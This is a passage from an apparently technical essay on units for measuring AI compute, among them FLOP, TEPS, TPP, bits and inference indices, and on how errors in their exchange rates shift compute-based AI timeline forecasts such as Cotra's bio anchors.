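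Measuring both gains from the old combination produces the opposite error. The new chip alone gives 1.5 and the new algorithm alone gives 1.2, so their product is only 1.8. The correct method is to change one thing at a time. Replacing the chip first gives 1.5 × 2 = 3, and replacing the algorithm first gives 1.2 × 2.5 = 3. But hardware's share of the total gain, on a logarithmic scale, is 37 per cent in the first order and 83 per cent in the second. Neither share is more correct, so a precise split has little meaning for a forecast.

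A single error of this kind has little effect. Using 5 instead of 3 would make Cotra's forecast about seven months too early. The error matters more if it affects the trend. If it happened with every new generation of chips, once every two years, a requirement that was ten years away would appear to be less than eight years away.

An estimate of DeepSeek-V3's training time could easily count the benefit of FP8 twice. The run achieved about 385 × 10¹² FLOP/s per GPU, or 39 per cent of the 16-bit peak. That 39 per cent already includes the speedup from FP8. Someone who knew that V3 used FP8 might still multiply it by the FP8 peak, which is twice as high, and predict 27 days of training instead of the actual 54.

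Forecasters can avoid most double counting by assigning each gain to one factor in the calculation. Changes that reduce the number of operations, such as mixture of experts, belong to algorithmic efficiency. Changes that make operations faster, such as FP8, belong to hardware, with a deduction for any extra operations they require. Improvements in scheduling and communication belong to utilisation. Figures for a whole system are the hardest to place. Chen and colleagues, for example, call for a thousandfold improvement in the efficiency of AI training and use within ten years, which means doubling it every year. They expect the gain to come from models, software and chips together, so treating it as a hardware trend and multiplying it by algorithmic progress would count the algorithmic gains twice.

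## Other units that have been proposed or used

A unit that measured useful work directly would spare forecasters most of the conversions between chips, number formats and algorithms. Researchers, regulators and chip buyers have tried units that count data movement, weight operations by the bit length of their numbers, or measure how much of a given task a chip can do.

### Traversed edges per second

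Traversed edges per second (TEPS) measures how fast a computer moves information. In the benchmark, the computer builds a large random graph, a network of points with lines (edges) between them. It then picks a starting point and follows edges outwards until it has reached every point connected to it. This takes little arithmetic, but the next piece of data may be anywhere in memory or on another machine. The score is the number of edges the computer follows per second.

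AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, by a group that researches AI timelines, uses this unit to compare computers with the brain. A brain cannot run the benchmark, but it is already a graph, with neurons as points and synapses as edges. AI Impacts therefore estimated how many synapses transmit a signal each second:

TEPS = number of synapses × signals per synapse per second

The brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each carrying an average of 0.1 to 2 signals per second, which amounts to 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ traversed edges per second (TEPS). This estimate uses the average firing rate of neurons because researchers had no good measurements of the signalling rate of synapses. The two rates match only if fast-firing neurons have about as many synapses as slow ones.

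The US supercomputer Sequoia held the record at the time, with 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS. The brain's performance in TEPS was somewhere between equal to Sequoia's and about thirty times higher. In FLOP/s, however, Sequoia is well ahead, since its peak of about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s is twenty times Carlsmith's figure for the brain.

AI Impacts also estimated a date for parity. A billion TEPS cost about $0.26 an hour, so matching the brain cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts guessed that TEPS per dollar would grow tenfold every four years, in which case the price would fall to $100 an hour, a high human wage, in 7 to 14 years. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, compared this with estimates based on computation:

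| Estimate | What it counts | When brain-level hardware would cost $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | Computation | Before 2015 |
| Ray Kurzweil | Computation | About 2019 |
| AI Impacts | TEPS | 2022 to 2029 |

Counting communication instead of computation put the estimated date of parity with the human brain three to ten years later than Kurzweil's estimate. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's estimates spanned about thirty years, but they were for emulating a brain, which may take much more hardware than matching its abilities.

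TEPS is only a partly independent check on the older estimates. AI Impacts presents it as relatively independent because signals between neurons are easier to count than the brain's "operations". However, one of Carlsmith's methods also starts from the number of signals crossing synapses each second, then multiplies it by an assumed number of FLOP per signal. TEPS avoids that speculative multiplication, but a mistake about synapses or firing rates would affect both estimates.

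The comparison also assumes that following an edge is equivalent to a neuron sending a signal, and that communication inside neurons doesn't matter. Each point in the benchmark's graphs has about 32 edges, while a neuron has several thousand connections. AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little.

A bigger problem for AI forecasts is that TEPS measures how fast a computer searches a random graph, which requires scattered memory accesses. Model designers try to avoid such accesses, and neural networks on GPUs instead load large blocks of weights in a predictable order. TEPS therefore suits a detailed brain simulation much better than a transformer.

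### Operations weighted by their length

US export controls have long needed a way to compare chips that use different number formats. Hawkins and Vuduc (2025), in *Back to Bits*, trace three attempts. A 1991 measure scaled operations by their number of bits in a non-linear way, and its successor in 2006 emphasised 64-bit arithmetic. Since 2022 the rules have used total processing performance (TPP):

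TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number

The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts. The rule excludes sparsity, so the doubled figures that vendors advertise for sparse operations don't affect the result.

The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, because halving the bits doubles its speed. TPP therefore removes most of the apparent growth that comes from switching to shorter numbers. In FP4, each GPU in a GB300 rack has a peak speed 15 times the H100's 16-bit peak, but its TPP of 60,000 is only 3.8 times as high.

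TPP's weighting assumes that a 4-bit operation is worth a quarter of a 16-bit one. Results from Kumar and colleagues' small models suggest a value of about 0.19, but Nvidia's NVFP4 training experiments suggest roughly 0.6. For running a trained model, a 4-bit operation is worth nearly as much as a 16-bit one. TPP therefore probably undervalues short formats for current AI work.

It also leaves out memory. After the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers, with a TPP just below one of the limits, 2,400:

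| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | 989 × 10¹² | 148 × 10¹² |
| TPP | 15,800 | 2,370 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Ridge point | 295 FLOP per byte | 37 FLOP per byte |

In training or prefill, where arithmetic is the bottleneck, the H100 is up to 6.7 times as fast as the H20. In decode for one user, the H20 can be 19 per cent faster, which makes each FLOP/s of its peak as useful as eight of the H100's. By the roofline formula, the H20 remains faster up to 44 FLOP per byte, or about 45 users at 16 bits if we ignore the users' caches. The rule had allowed a chip that was poor for training large models but competitive for running them.

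In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 and other chips that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. The current rule sets limits on both arithmetic and memory bandwidth. The government considers licences for China case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H20 and H200 are under both limits, while the GB300 exceeds both.

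A limit on DRAM bandwidth still does not cover chips that keep their weights in SRAM. Groq's first-generation chip has no DRAM, so its bandwidth under this rule is zero, even though it reads its weights at 80 terabytes per second, twenty times the H20's rate.

### Bits of information

Hawkins and Vuduc want to replace such adjustments with a unit derived from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to analyse communication. Shannon measured the uncertainty of a variable X by its entropy, in bits:

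H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of each possible value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Hawkins and Vuduc define the work an operation does as the mutual information between its inputs X and its outputs Y:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the output that remains once the inputs are known. On a chip that makes no random errors, H(Y|X) is zero, so the work equals the entropy of the output.

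Hawkins and Vuduc define a circuit's compute-channel capacity as the highest entropy its output can have under any choice of inputs. For example, a circuit that multiplies two whole numbers from 0 to 3 can output only 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 9. Entropy is highest when these seven products are equally likely, so the capacity is log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits. A real workload would score lower. If all inputs are equally likely, for instance, 7 of the 16 combinations give 0, and the entropy is 2.4 bits, or 85 per cent of capacity. Because capacity depends only on the hardware, a chip maker could multiply it by the number of operations per second and list the result on a data sheet in bits per second.

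TPP is a rough version of this measure. It counts the same multiplication as 4 bits, the combined length of its inputs, regardless of how many different results are possible.

The information measure has some advantages over FLOP and TPP. If one input to a multiplication is known in advance to be zero, the product is certain and the operation scores zero, which resolves the dispute over whether to use sparse or dense figures. Random errors lower the score, so the measure could cover analogue chips, which compute imprecisely. It also treats moving data as a computation whose output equals its input, so the roofline model could compare bits computed with bits moved instead of FLOP with bytes.

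An information-based score does not measure usefulness, since copying random data from one place to another scores highly but teaches a network nothing. The score also depends on what counts as one operation. Suppose a circuit multiplies 4,096 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products into one 32-bit result. If this counts as a single operation, it can score at most 32 bits, the length of its output. If each multiplication counts separately, the limit is 16 bits each, or about 65,000 bits in total. Matrix multiplication consists of such sums, so engineers would have to agree on what counts as one operation before they could compare two accelerators.

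Hawkins and Vuduc do not test whether their unit predicts how fast a chip trains or runs a neural network. Even if it does, the unit would not correct for differences between neural architectures.

### H100-equivalents

Analysts often add up the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents. They divide each chip's peak speed, usually in 8-bit arithmetic, by the H100's. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the total had passed 15 million by January 2026.

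Counting H100-equivalents is more informative than counting chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 per chip. The number of chips shipped rose by about 65 per cent from the previous quarter while their total computing power doubled, so the average chip was about 20 per cent more powerful.

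Fixing the format at 8 bits also avoids the jump in measured FLOP/s when chips switch to FP4. But an H100-equivalent is still FLOP/s divided by a constant, so, like FLOP/s, it doesn't account for memory or the links between chips. A thousand H100s and a thousand H20s count as 1,150 H100-equivalents, which is right for compute-bound training. Single-user decode, however, depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and their combined bandwidth equals that of about 2,190 H100s.

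### An index for running AI agents

Epoch AI now uses a separate measure for inference (running trained models). *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced this measure, the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index models how much of a fixed workload each chip can handle and expresses the result in GB300-equivalents. The workload is agentic, meaning that the AI uses tools to carry out long tasks.

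According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 has about 25 times the H100's capacity for this work, but only 2.5 times its 8-bit FLOP/s. FLOP/s therefore understates the newer chip's advantage by a factor of about ten. Links between GPUs also affect capacity. A GPU in a 72-GPU GB300 rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of one in an eight-GPU B300 server, although both use the same generation of silicon.

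The index distinguishes three quantities:

throughput per chip = requests served at once per chip × tokens per second for each request

Serving more requests at once usually raises throughput but slows each answer, so a comparison has to specify how fast the answers should be.

A simplified calculation, separate from Epoch AI's model, shows how the gap can become so large. Suppose each group of linked GPUs holds one copy of Kimi K2.6, with 500 gigabytes of weights, and arithmetic is never the bottleneck. For every token it generates, the group has to read all the weights and then every user's cache. The faster the users want their answers, the less time remains for reading caches, and the fewer users each GPU can serve. At peak bandwidth, each GPU's share of the caches can be at most:

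| Tokens per second for each user | H100 server (8 GPUs) | B300 server (8 GPUs) | GB300 rack (72 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 17 GB | 128 GB | 184 GB |
| 50 | 4.5 GB | 98 GB | 153 GB |
| 55 | none | 83 GB | 139 GB |

At 42 tokens per second per user, a GPU in the GB300 rack can serve about 11 times as many users as an H100. At 50 the ratio is 34, and at 55 the H100 server cannot read the weights fast enough. The GB300's bandwidth per GPU is only 2.4 times the H100's, so most of its advantage comes from sharing the weights among 72 GPUs, which leaves nearly all of each GPU's memory and bandwidth for users. A smaller model would shrink the gap, because its weights would take up less of the H100 server's bandwidth.

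In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) combines the index with chip sales and finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The average unit of 8-bit compute could therefore do about 77 per cent more agentic work than a year earlier. Someone who used compute to project how many agents the world could run would have missed this gain.

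Projecting the difference forward would be risky. If it continued for ten years, a unit of 8-bit compute would support about 300 times as much agentic work. Moving from eight-GPU servers to 72-GPU racks is a large step that chip makers cannot repeat every year, and once the weights take up little of a rack's bandwidth, linking more GPUs helps much less.

### Measured workloads

Epoch AI's index relies on a model of each chip. Benchmarks time real systems, so they capture software and other details that a model may miss. For example, SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* describes a benchmark built from programming sessions that users of Anthropic's Claude Code agreed to share. The benchmark removes the prompts and code but keeps the length and timing of each request, the text that requests have in common, and the points where an agent starts sub-agents. Testers can replay the same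 pattern on different systems.

Even a measured result describes only one way of using a machine. Nexithon Technologies reports two results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, the next generation of 72-GPU rack, from a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons:

| | 5 requests at once | 1,536 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens per second | 804 | 48,929 |
| Tokens per second for each request | 161 | 32 |
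| Wait for the first token (90th percentile) | 0.2 seconds | 9.2 seconds |

Total throughput is 61 times higher at the larger load, but each user waits much longer for an answer, which then arrives at a fifth of the speed. Some buyers therefore prefer goodput, which counts only requests completed within set time limits. Throughput can keep rising with load after goodput has started to fall, because the system accepts more requests than it can finish in time.

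Goodput and throughput also depend on equipment that no chip specification covers. WEKA, a storage company, and the cloud provider Nebius tested a server with eight B300s on agentic programming sessions. With a shared store for earlier results, the same GPUs produced 3.7 times as many tokens per hour as they did using only HBM. Without the store, 60 per cent of the prefill work repeated earlier calculations. A FLOP count would have included these repeated operations, although the task did not require them. WEKA has an interest in showing that storage matters, but the mechanism is plausible because agents resend much of the same text with each request.

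Software improvements also change the results over time. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that Nvidia made the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 run 2.7 times as fast in six months on the same hardware. A chip's rating in tokens per second can therefore rise without any change to the chip, and a forecaster who treated the increase as hardware progress could count software progress twice. The benchmark can also encourage software improvements. SemiAnalysis says AgentX led its partners to contribute more than 50 improvements to open software for running models.

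EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark from researchers at the University of Edinburgh, its supercomputing centre EPCC and Imperial College London. The benchmark maps which hardware suits which workload by cost, speed and accuracy, instead of giving each chip a single score. It covers Nvidia and AMD GPUs as well as chips from Tenstorrent and Cerebras. The researchers note that the cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same. The map helps a buyer with a known workload, but a forecaster who needs a total for the whole world still has to choose one workload and convert every chip's capacity to it.

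### A separate model for each type of chip

A 2026 proposal for fine-grained tracking is to drop the common unit and forecast each type of chip separately. The argument is that past trends in FLOP/s came mostly from GPUs and similar chips, which improved in predictable ways. Chips that rely on SRAM, compute inside memory or have a model built into their circuits have different limits, so the GPU trend is a poor guide to them.

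Under the proposal, researchers would keep a profile of each type of chip that records what limits it at three levels: its design, the process of designing and manufacturing it, and its use in data centres. Cerebras, for example, depends on how many wafer-sized processors its manufacturer, TSMC, can produce. For GPUs, much of the problem is low utilisation. The researchers would then follow the investments and inventions aimed at each limit and estimate how quickly that type of chip would improve if one of them succeeded.

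This approach could give warning of a sudden change that a single trend line would miss. It also covers advances in how chips are designed. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, says converting the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months, and an AI tool now does it overnight on one GPU. Faster design would make specialised chips cheaper to develop, but a trend in FLOP/s per chip would show this only after the chips came out.

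However, each profile needs its own assumptions, often based on only two or three generations of chips. Adding the profiles into a total supply of compute also requires converting between types, which brings back the original problem, although researchers could solve it separately for training and inference. The extra detail may matter little for the next few years. According to the proposal, GPUs will probably remain dominant until 2028, so extrapolating from them may not cause large errors before then.

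### Why regulators still count operations

Units that better reflect useful work usually require more information to apply. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the plain count of operations because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a cloud provider can check it without learning trade secrets. They also argue that the count rises with cost, so a threshold based on it spares small developers, and that such a threshold is hard to evade because cutting compute generally produces a weaker model.

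Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for risk, so they want compute thresholds to act only as an initial filter. A developer whose model crosses one should have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results should determine which safeguards the model needs. They consider capability tests and effective compute better proxies for risk but much harder to measure. Capability tests also come too late for an initial filter, because they need a trained model.

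Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that better algorithms weaken the link between compute and ability only gradually, so regulators have time to adjust. Whether they have enough time depends on how fast they act. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 3 × 10²³ in two years, far below the EU's threshold.

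A second weakness is that two models with nearly equal total training compute can differ greatly in ability because of improvements made after pretraining. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times the original training compute. Fine-tuning, which is further training on more specific data, usually takes about 1 per cent of that compute, though it took 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of. They recommend counting pretraining alone, partly because including fine-tuning would barely change the total.

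Only part of this defence applies to forecasting. Forecasters need a unit that applies to chips and models nobody has built yet, but it doesn't have to resist evasion, and they can use estimates too rough for a legal dispute. Decades of FLOP/s data exist, and researchers can at least attempt to express the brain's activity in FLOP. Epoch AI's inference index is more accurate for today's agents, but it requires a specific workload, and nobody knows what workload an AI in 2040 will run.

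## Whether these problems break compute-based estimates or only add error

The case against compute-based forecasts consists of four claims:

1. Forecasters find a date by equating the FLOP that an AI requires with the FLOP that developers can supply.
2. What a FLOP achieves varies with the chip, the number format and the design of the network.
3. Nobody knows the exchange rates well enough to correct for this, or the rates change too quickly for a correction to last.
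4. The resulting errors are large compared with the uncertainty that forecasters already state.

Each of the four claims is true of only some parts of a forecast. If all four were true of every part, compute-based forecasts would be close to worthless.

### Objections to the four claims

Forecasters adjust both the compute requirement and the compute supply before comparing them. Cotra adjusted the supply for utilisation and better algorithms. She also set the AI model's computation above her estimate for the brain, partly because of how sophisticated the network designs of 2020 seemed to her. Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy extends her work to estimate how fast AI would improve as it approached human ability. It likewise multiplies physical compute by a factor for software. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE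 model both use Cotra's method to set the compute requirement, so they share any flaw in it.

These conversions are coarse, however. They use a single utilisation figure for every chip, and the requirement still depends on Carlsmith's assumption of ample memory and fast links.

The second claim is true, but the most extreme exchange rates compare systems that nobody would substitute for one another. Developers don't train large models on Groq's chips, and they drop network designs that run badly. Among the training runs described earlier, utilisation ranged from 21 to 51 per cent, a factor of 2.4. The range is much wider when chips run trained models. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens per second running Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts, a 40-fold difference.

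Whether the exchange rates are unknown depends on which ones a forecaster needs. For existing chips, the roofline model gives an upper limit, and benchmarks show how far real systems fall short of it. The rate between older and newer algorithms is much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how quickly the training compute for a given ability falls. Epoch AI found that it halves about every eight months, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold a year, and a separate study by Gundlach and colleagues put it at around threefold. The more recent estimates are higher:

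| Source | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Years for effective compute to grow 100,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3-fold | 7.5 |
| Estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 2.8- to 4-fold | 4.3 to 5.0 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 3.7 |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | 16- to 60-fold | 2.1 to 2.8 |

The last column assumes that physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year. The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The usual threefold figure covers pretraining between 2012 and 2023. The estimate from MIRI, an AI risk research institute, covers 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages of training. It tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute, so it describes how fast the compute needed to catch up falls, which may differ from how fast the frontier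 advances.

The fourth claim is mostly false for the compute requirement. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's distribution gives non-negligible probability to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. The medians of her six anchors alone, weighted as she weights them, have a standard deviation of about 3.1 orders of magnitude, whereas a tenfold error is only one order of magnitude.

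The claim is much stronger for supply. According to the same comment, Cotra used a single value for each supply trend, so her final probabilities don't account for the possibility that she was wrong about those trends. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, made a similar criticism and concluded that the model was overconfident.

A reply to the comment points out that adding the missing uncertainty would make both early and late dates more likely. Unreliable exchange rates are therefore not in themselves a reason to expect a later date, and Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* criticises people who concluded from the model's flaws that advanced AI must be far away.

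### How an error moves the date

Suppose effective compute is S today and grows by a factor of g each year. It reaches a requirement R after

t = ln(R / S) / ln g

years. If the true requirement is k times larger, or the true supply is k times smaller, the date moves back by

shift = ln k / ln g

The shift depends on the growth rate but not on how far away the date was. Cotra's trends after 2025 make supply grow about 2.5-fold a year. Alexander gives 3.6-fold as the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected and 10.7-fold as the growth that occurred. The formula then gives these shifts:

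| Size of the error | 2.5-fold growth | 3.6-fold growth | 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 9 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 10-fold | 2.5 years | 1.8 years | 1.0 year |
| 100-fold | 5.0 years | 3.6 years | 1.9 years |

The faster effective compute grows, the less a given error shifts the forecast date. At the actual growth rate, a forecaster could be wrong by a factor of 100 about what an operation achieves and miss the date by less than two years. But this holds only if the error stays the same size and growth continues.

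### Five kinds of error

#### Constant factors

Estimating a brain-based compute requirement in 16-bit operations when the work needs 32-bit ones creates a sixfold error. This error moves the forecast date by 1.4 years if growth is 3.6-fold a year and by nine months if it is 10.7-fold.

A constant error can also cancel out. Suppose a forecaster thinks that transformative AI needs 100,000 times the compute of today's best model, but overestimates that model's compute fourfold. The requirement and the current supply are then both four times too high, but the forecast date does not change because it depends only on their ratio. For brain-based estimates, researchers estimate the brain's FLOP/s from neurons and synapses but the supply of compute from chips, so there is no reason to expect errors in the two to cancel.

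#### Random errors

Some exchange rates will be too high and others too low, with no tendency either way. If these errors are independent of the rest of the forecast, their squares add up. Take a requirement with a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude, about that of Cotra's anchors, and an exchange rate that is uncertain by 0.5, or a factor of about three:

√(3² + 0.5²) = 3.04

This widens the spread of dates by about a month at 3.6-fold growth. Even five independent errors of that size would raise the standard deviation only to 3.2. A single exchange rate would have to be uncertain by a factor of about 24 to widen the spread by a tenth.

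Random errors matter more in precise, short-range forecasts. If someone predicts the compute of next year's largest training run with a standard deviation of 0.5, a further independent error of 0.5 raises the standard deviation by 41 per cent, to 0.71.

#### Drift

Drift occurs when an exchange rate keeps moving in one direction. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. If that difference lasted five years, it would compound to

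(4.6 / 2.6)⁵ ≈ 17

Drift therefore lengthens the predicted wait by a constant proportion. Someone who used the growth of compute to predict when the world could run a given number of agents would overestimate the wait by 60 per cent, which is about seven months for an event one year away and six years for an event ten years away.

Drift can also stop by itself when a different part of the system becomes the bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that total memory bandwidth grows 4.1-fold a year and compute 3.4-fold. As bandwidth gets ahead, arithmetic starts to limit more of the work that was memory-bound, and Epoch AI found that capacity to run a fixed model on prompts of fixed length should grow about 3.4-fold a year. The gap between 4.6 and 2.6 may close in the same way.

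Even so, uncertainty about drift, which Cotra's method leaves out, can exceed all the uncertainty in the requirement. If yearly growth in effective compute is uncertain by a factor of 1.6 and the error is the same every year, supply after 20 years is uncertain by about 4 orders of magnitude. Combining this with an independent uncertainty of 3 orders of magnitude in the requirement gives a standard deviation of about 5.

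#### Limits that appear with scale

Some exchange rates are stable up to a certain size of training run and then get worse. For example, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model predicts that utilisation falls above roughly 10²⁸ FLOP for H100s with ordinary networks. If a developer increased its number of GPUs fivefold each year beyond that point, useful arithmetic would grow only 2.9- to 3.3-fold a year. The resulting delay is modest. With algorithms improving threefold a year, a tenfold increase in effective compute would take about one year, compared with ten months if utilisation didn't fall.

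A hard ceiling on the size of a run has a larger effect. If physical compute stopped growing, effective compute would rise only as fast as algorithms improved, and each further factor of ten would take 2.1 years. If algorithmic progress stopped too, effective compute would stop growing and the forecast could not give a date.

A limit of this kind breaks the extrapolation because a constant correction to utilisation can't represent it. Forecasters can still model it as a change in g at a certain scale. They also have to check whether the requirement lies beyond the limit, because better algorithms may lower the requirement below the limit first.

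#### No defined exchange rate

Sometimes no number of operations on one system can match what another achieves. If rounding permanently damages a network, as Kim and colleagues argue, then a low-precision network's loss has a floor that no amount of compute can get it below. As the target loss approaches that floor, the exchange rate goes to infinity. Something similar happens if users want 55 tokens per second but an eight-GPU server cannot read the model from memory fast enough. Adding more servers of the same kind, each with its own copy of the model, would serve more users but would not speed up any single answer.

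The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a broader version of this objection to Cotra's forecast. He expected a paradigm change that would not fit into a smooth term for algorithmic progress. Alexander compares this to aeroplanes, which engineers could build in 1920 but nobody could in 1900. No amount of effort with the best methods of 1900 would have been enough, so converting them into those of 1920 would make no sense.

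Cotra allowed for such cases. She distinguished steady progress from breakthroughs that make training feasible where it had been astronomically expensive or impossible, and she assigned 10 per cent of her probability to requirements far above all her anchors. Forecasters can do little more than this when there is no conversion to estimate.

So far, compute-based forecasts have not needed an exchange rate between the computation used by old and new methods. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander finds no paradigm shift by 2026 that would require one. He sees a change of pace around 2024, when models began to use more computation while answering, but considers it too small to explain the forecast's error. Yudkowsky also argued that researchers would look for better methods if existing ones turned out to be too slow, so a switch to methods with no defined exchange rate could bring the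 date forward.

### A brain-sized model on current racks

Cotra's central model illustrates the difference between these errors. Its 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, stored at 4 bits each, take up 150 terabytes. Holding them would require 12 GB200 racks, or eight GB300 racks at 20.7 terabytes each. Yet one copy running at human speed would use only about 1 per cent of a single GB300 rack's arithmetic capacity.

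The weights must also reach the arithmetic units fast enough. Cotra based her range of 0.1 to 10 passes per second on synapse firing rates, human speaking and reading speeds, and human reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds. A dense transformer of this size would need about 17 passes per second to use her 10¹⁶ FLOP.

Eight racks can read 150 terabytes about 31 times per second at peak bandwidth, which is enough to run the model at human speed. At the 30 per cent of peak that Epoch AI estimated for real servers, they can read it only nine times per second, and the model would run at about half of human speed. Matching human speed would then take 15 racks.

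#### Running many copies

As on the GB200 racks, most of this mismatch disappears when hundreds of copies share one set of weights. But each copy also needs memory for its context, the text it is working on. Kimi K2.6 stores about 35 kilobytes per token, and a model with 300 times as many parameters would probably store more. Suppose the brain-sized model needs 1 megabyte per token and processes 17 tokens per second. An hour of context then takes up 60 gigabytes, and an eight-hour working day takes up 480. Ignoring the arithmetic for attention and any delays between racks, the requirements are:

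| Copies | Context per copy | Racks needed for arithmetic | Racks needed including memory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.01 | 8 | 860 |
| 100 | 1 hour | 0.9 | 8 | 9 |
| 800 | 1 hour | 7.4 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 800 | 8 hours | 7.4 | 26 | 3.5 |

All of these figures assume peak performance. At 30 per cent of peak bandwidth, copies with an hour of context would need 20 racks, and copies with a full day of context would need 52. A forecaster who counted only arithmetic but assumed one-third utilisation, as Cotra did for training, would predict about 22 racks, which is a good estimate for an hour of context but less than half of what a full day requires.

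Context memory becomes the largest hardware requirement if each copy has to keep more context. With 20 working days of context each, 800 copies would need about 380 racks, roughly 50 times as many as their arithmetic requires. Developers would probably have the model summarise older text or use a design that stores less of it. The amount of useful work per unit of arithmetic would then depend on how well these methods preserve the information required for the task.

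The error also depends on Cotra's uncertain ratio of computation to parameters. Her ranges allow between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters for the same 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At 4 bits per parameter, the smallest model would fit into a quarter of one rack, while the largest would fill about 2,400 racks. She thought smaller models somewhat more likely, because researchers would try to reduce the parameter count to need less training data.

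#### What the mismatch changes

The 860-fold mismatch hardly affects the date of the first brain-sized model. Nvidia had sold about 21,000 GB300 racks by the end of 2025, so many companies could get eight of them. Training such a model costs far more than running one copy, and memory limits training much less than it limits running the model.

The mismatch greatly affects how many AIs the world could run. Based on arithmetic alone, those 21,000 racks could run about 2.3 million copies. If each copy needed its own set of weights, the racks could run only about 2,600. If copies shared weights in groups of 800 and had eight hours of context, the racks could run around 650,000. A forecast of AI's economic effects could use any of these numbers, so forecasters have to specify how the copies would work together.

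### What happened to Cotra's forecast

With six years of data, we can now see which errors mattered. In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's model with newer estimates from Epoch AI, and Alexander applied the comparison to Cotra's forecast. The table uses Alexander's figures, except for the physical compute forecast, which is his forecast for effective compute divided by the one for algorithms.

| Yearly growth | Forecast | Actual |
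|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts of spending and FLOP per dollar were close. Some of the remaining error in physical compute comes from their leaving out the trend towards longer training runs. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 77 per cent of the total error.

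*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* predicted that the price of computation would halve every three to four years, rather than every 2.5 years as Cotra expected, and put the chance that her long-run hardware milestones were too optimistic at about 80 per cent. A reply suggested that specialised chips, better networking and lower precision could make the price of AI computation fall faster than that of computation in general. So far the hardware trend has not been the main weakness of Cotra's forecast, though five years of evidence is too little to settle a disagreement about a fifty-year trend.

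Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The compute needed halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative model, which might also need advances in several skills.

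If she had used the image-recognition rate unchanged, her estimate would still have been far below the actual threefold growth. Her adjustment accounts for about 31 per cent of the error in the algorithmic term, and her choice of source accounts for the rest. Alexander explains that later research found progress to be about ten times faster on some tasks than on others. Matching AlexNet was an easy task with few improvements left to find, while many remained in advancing the frontier.

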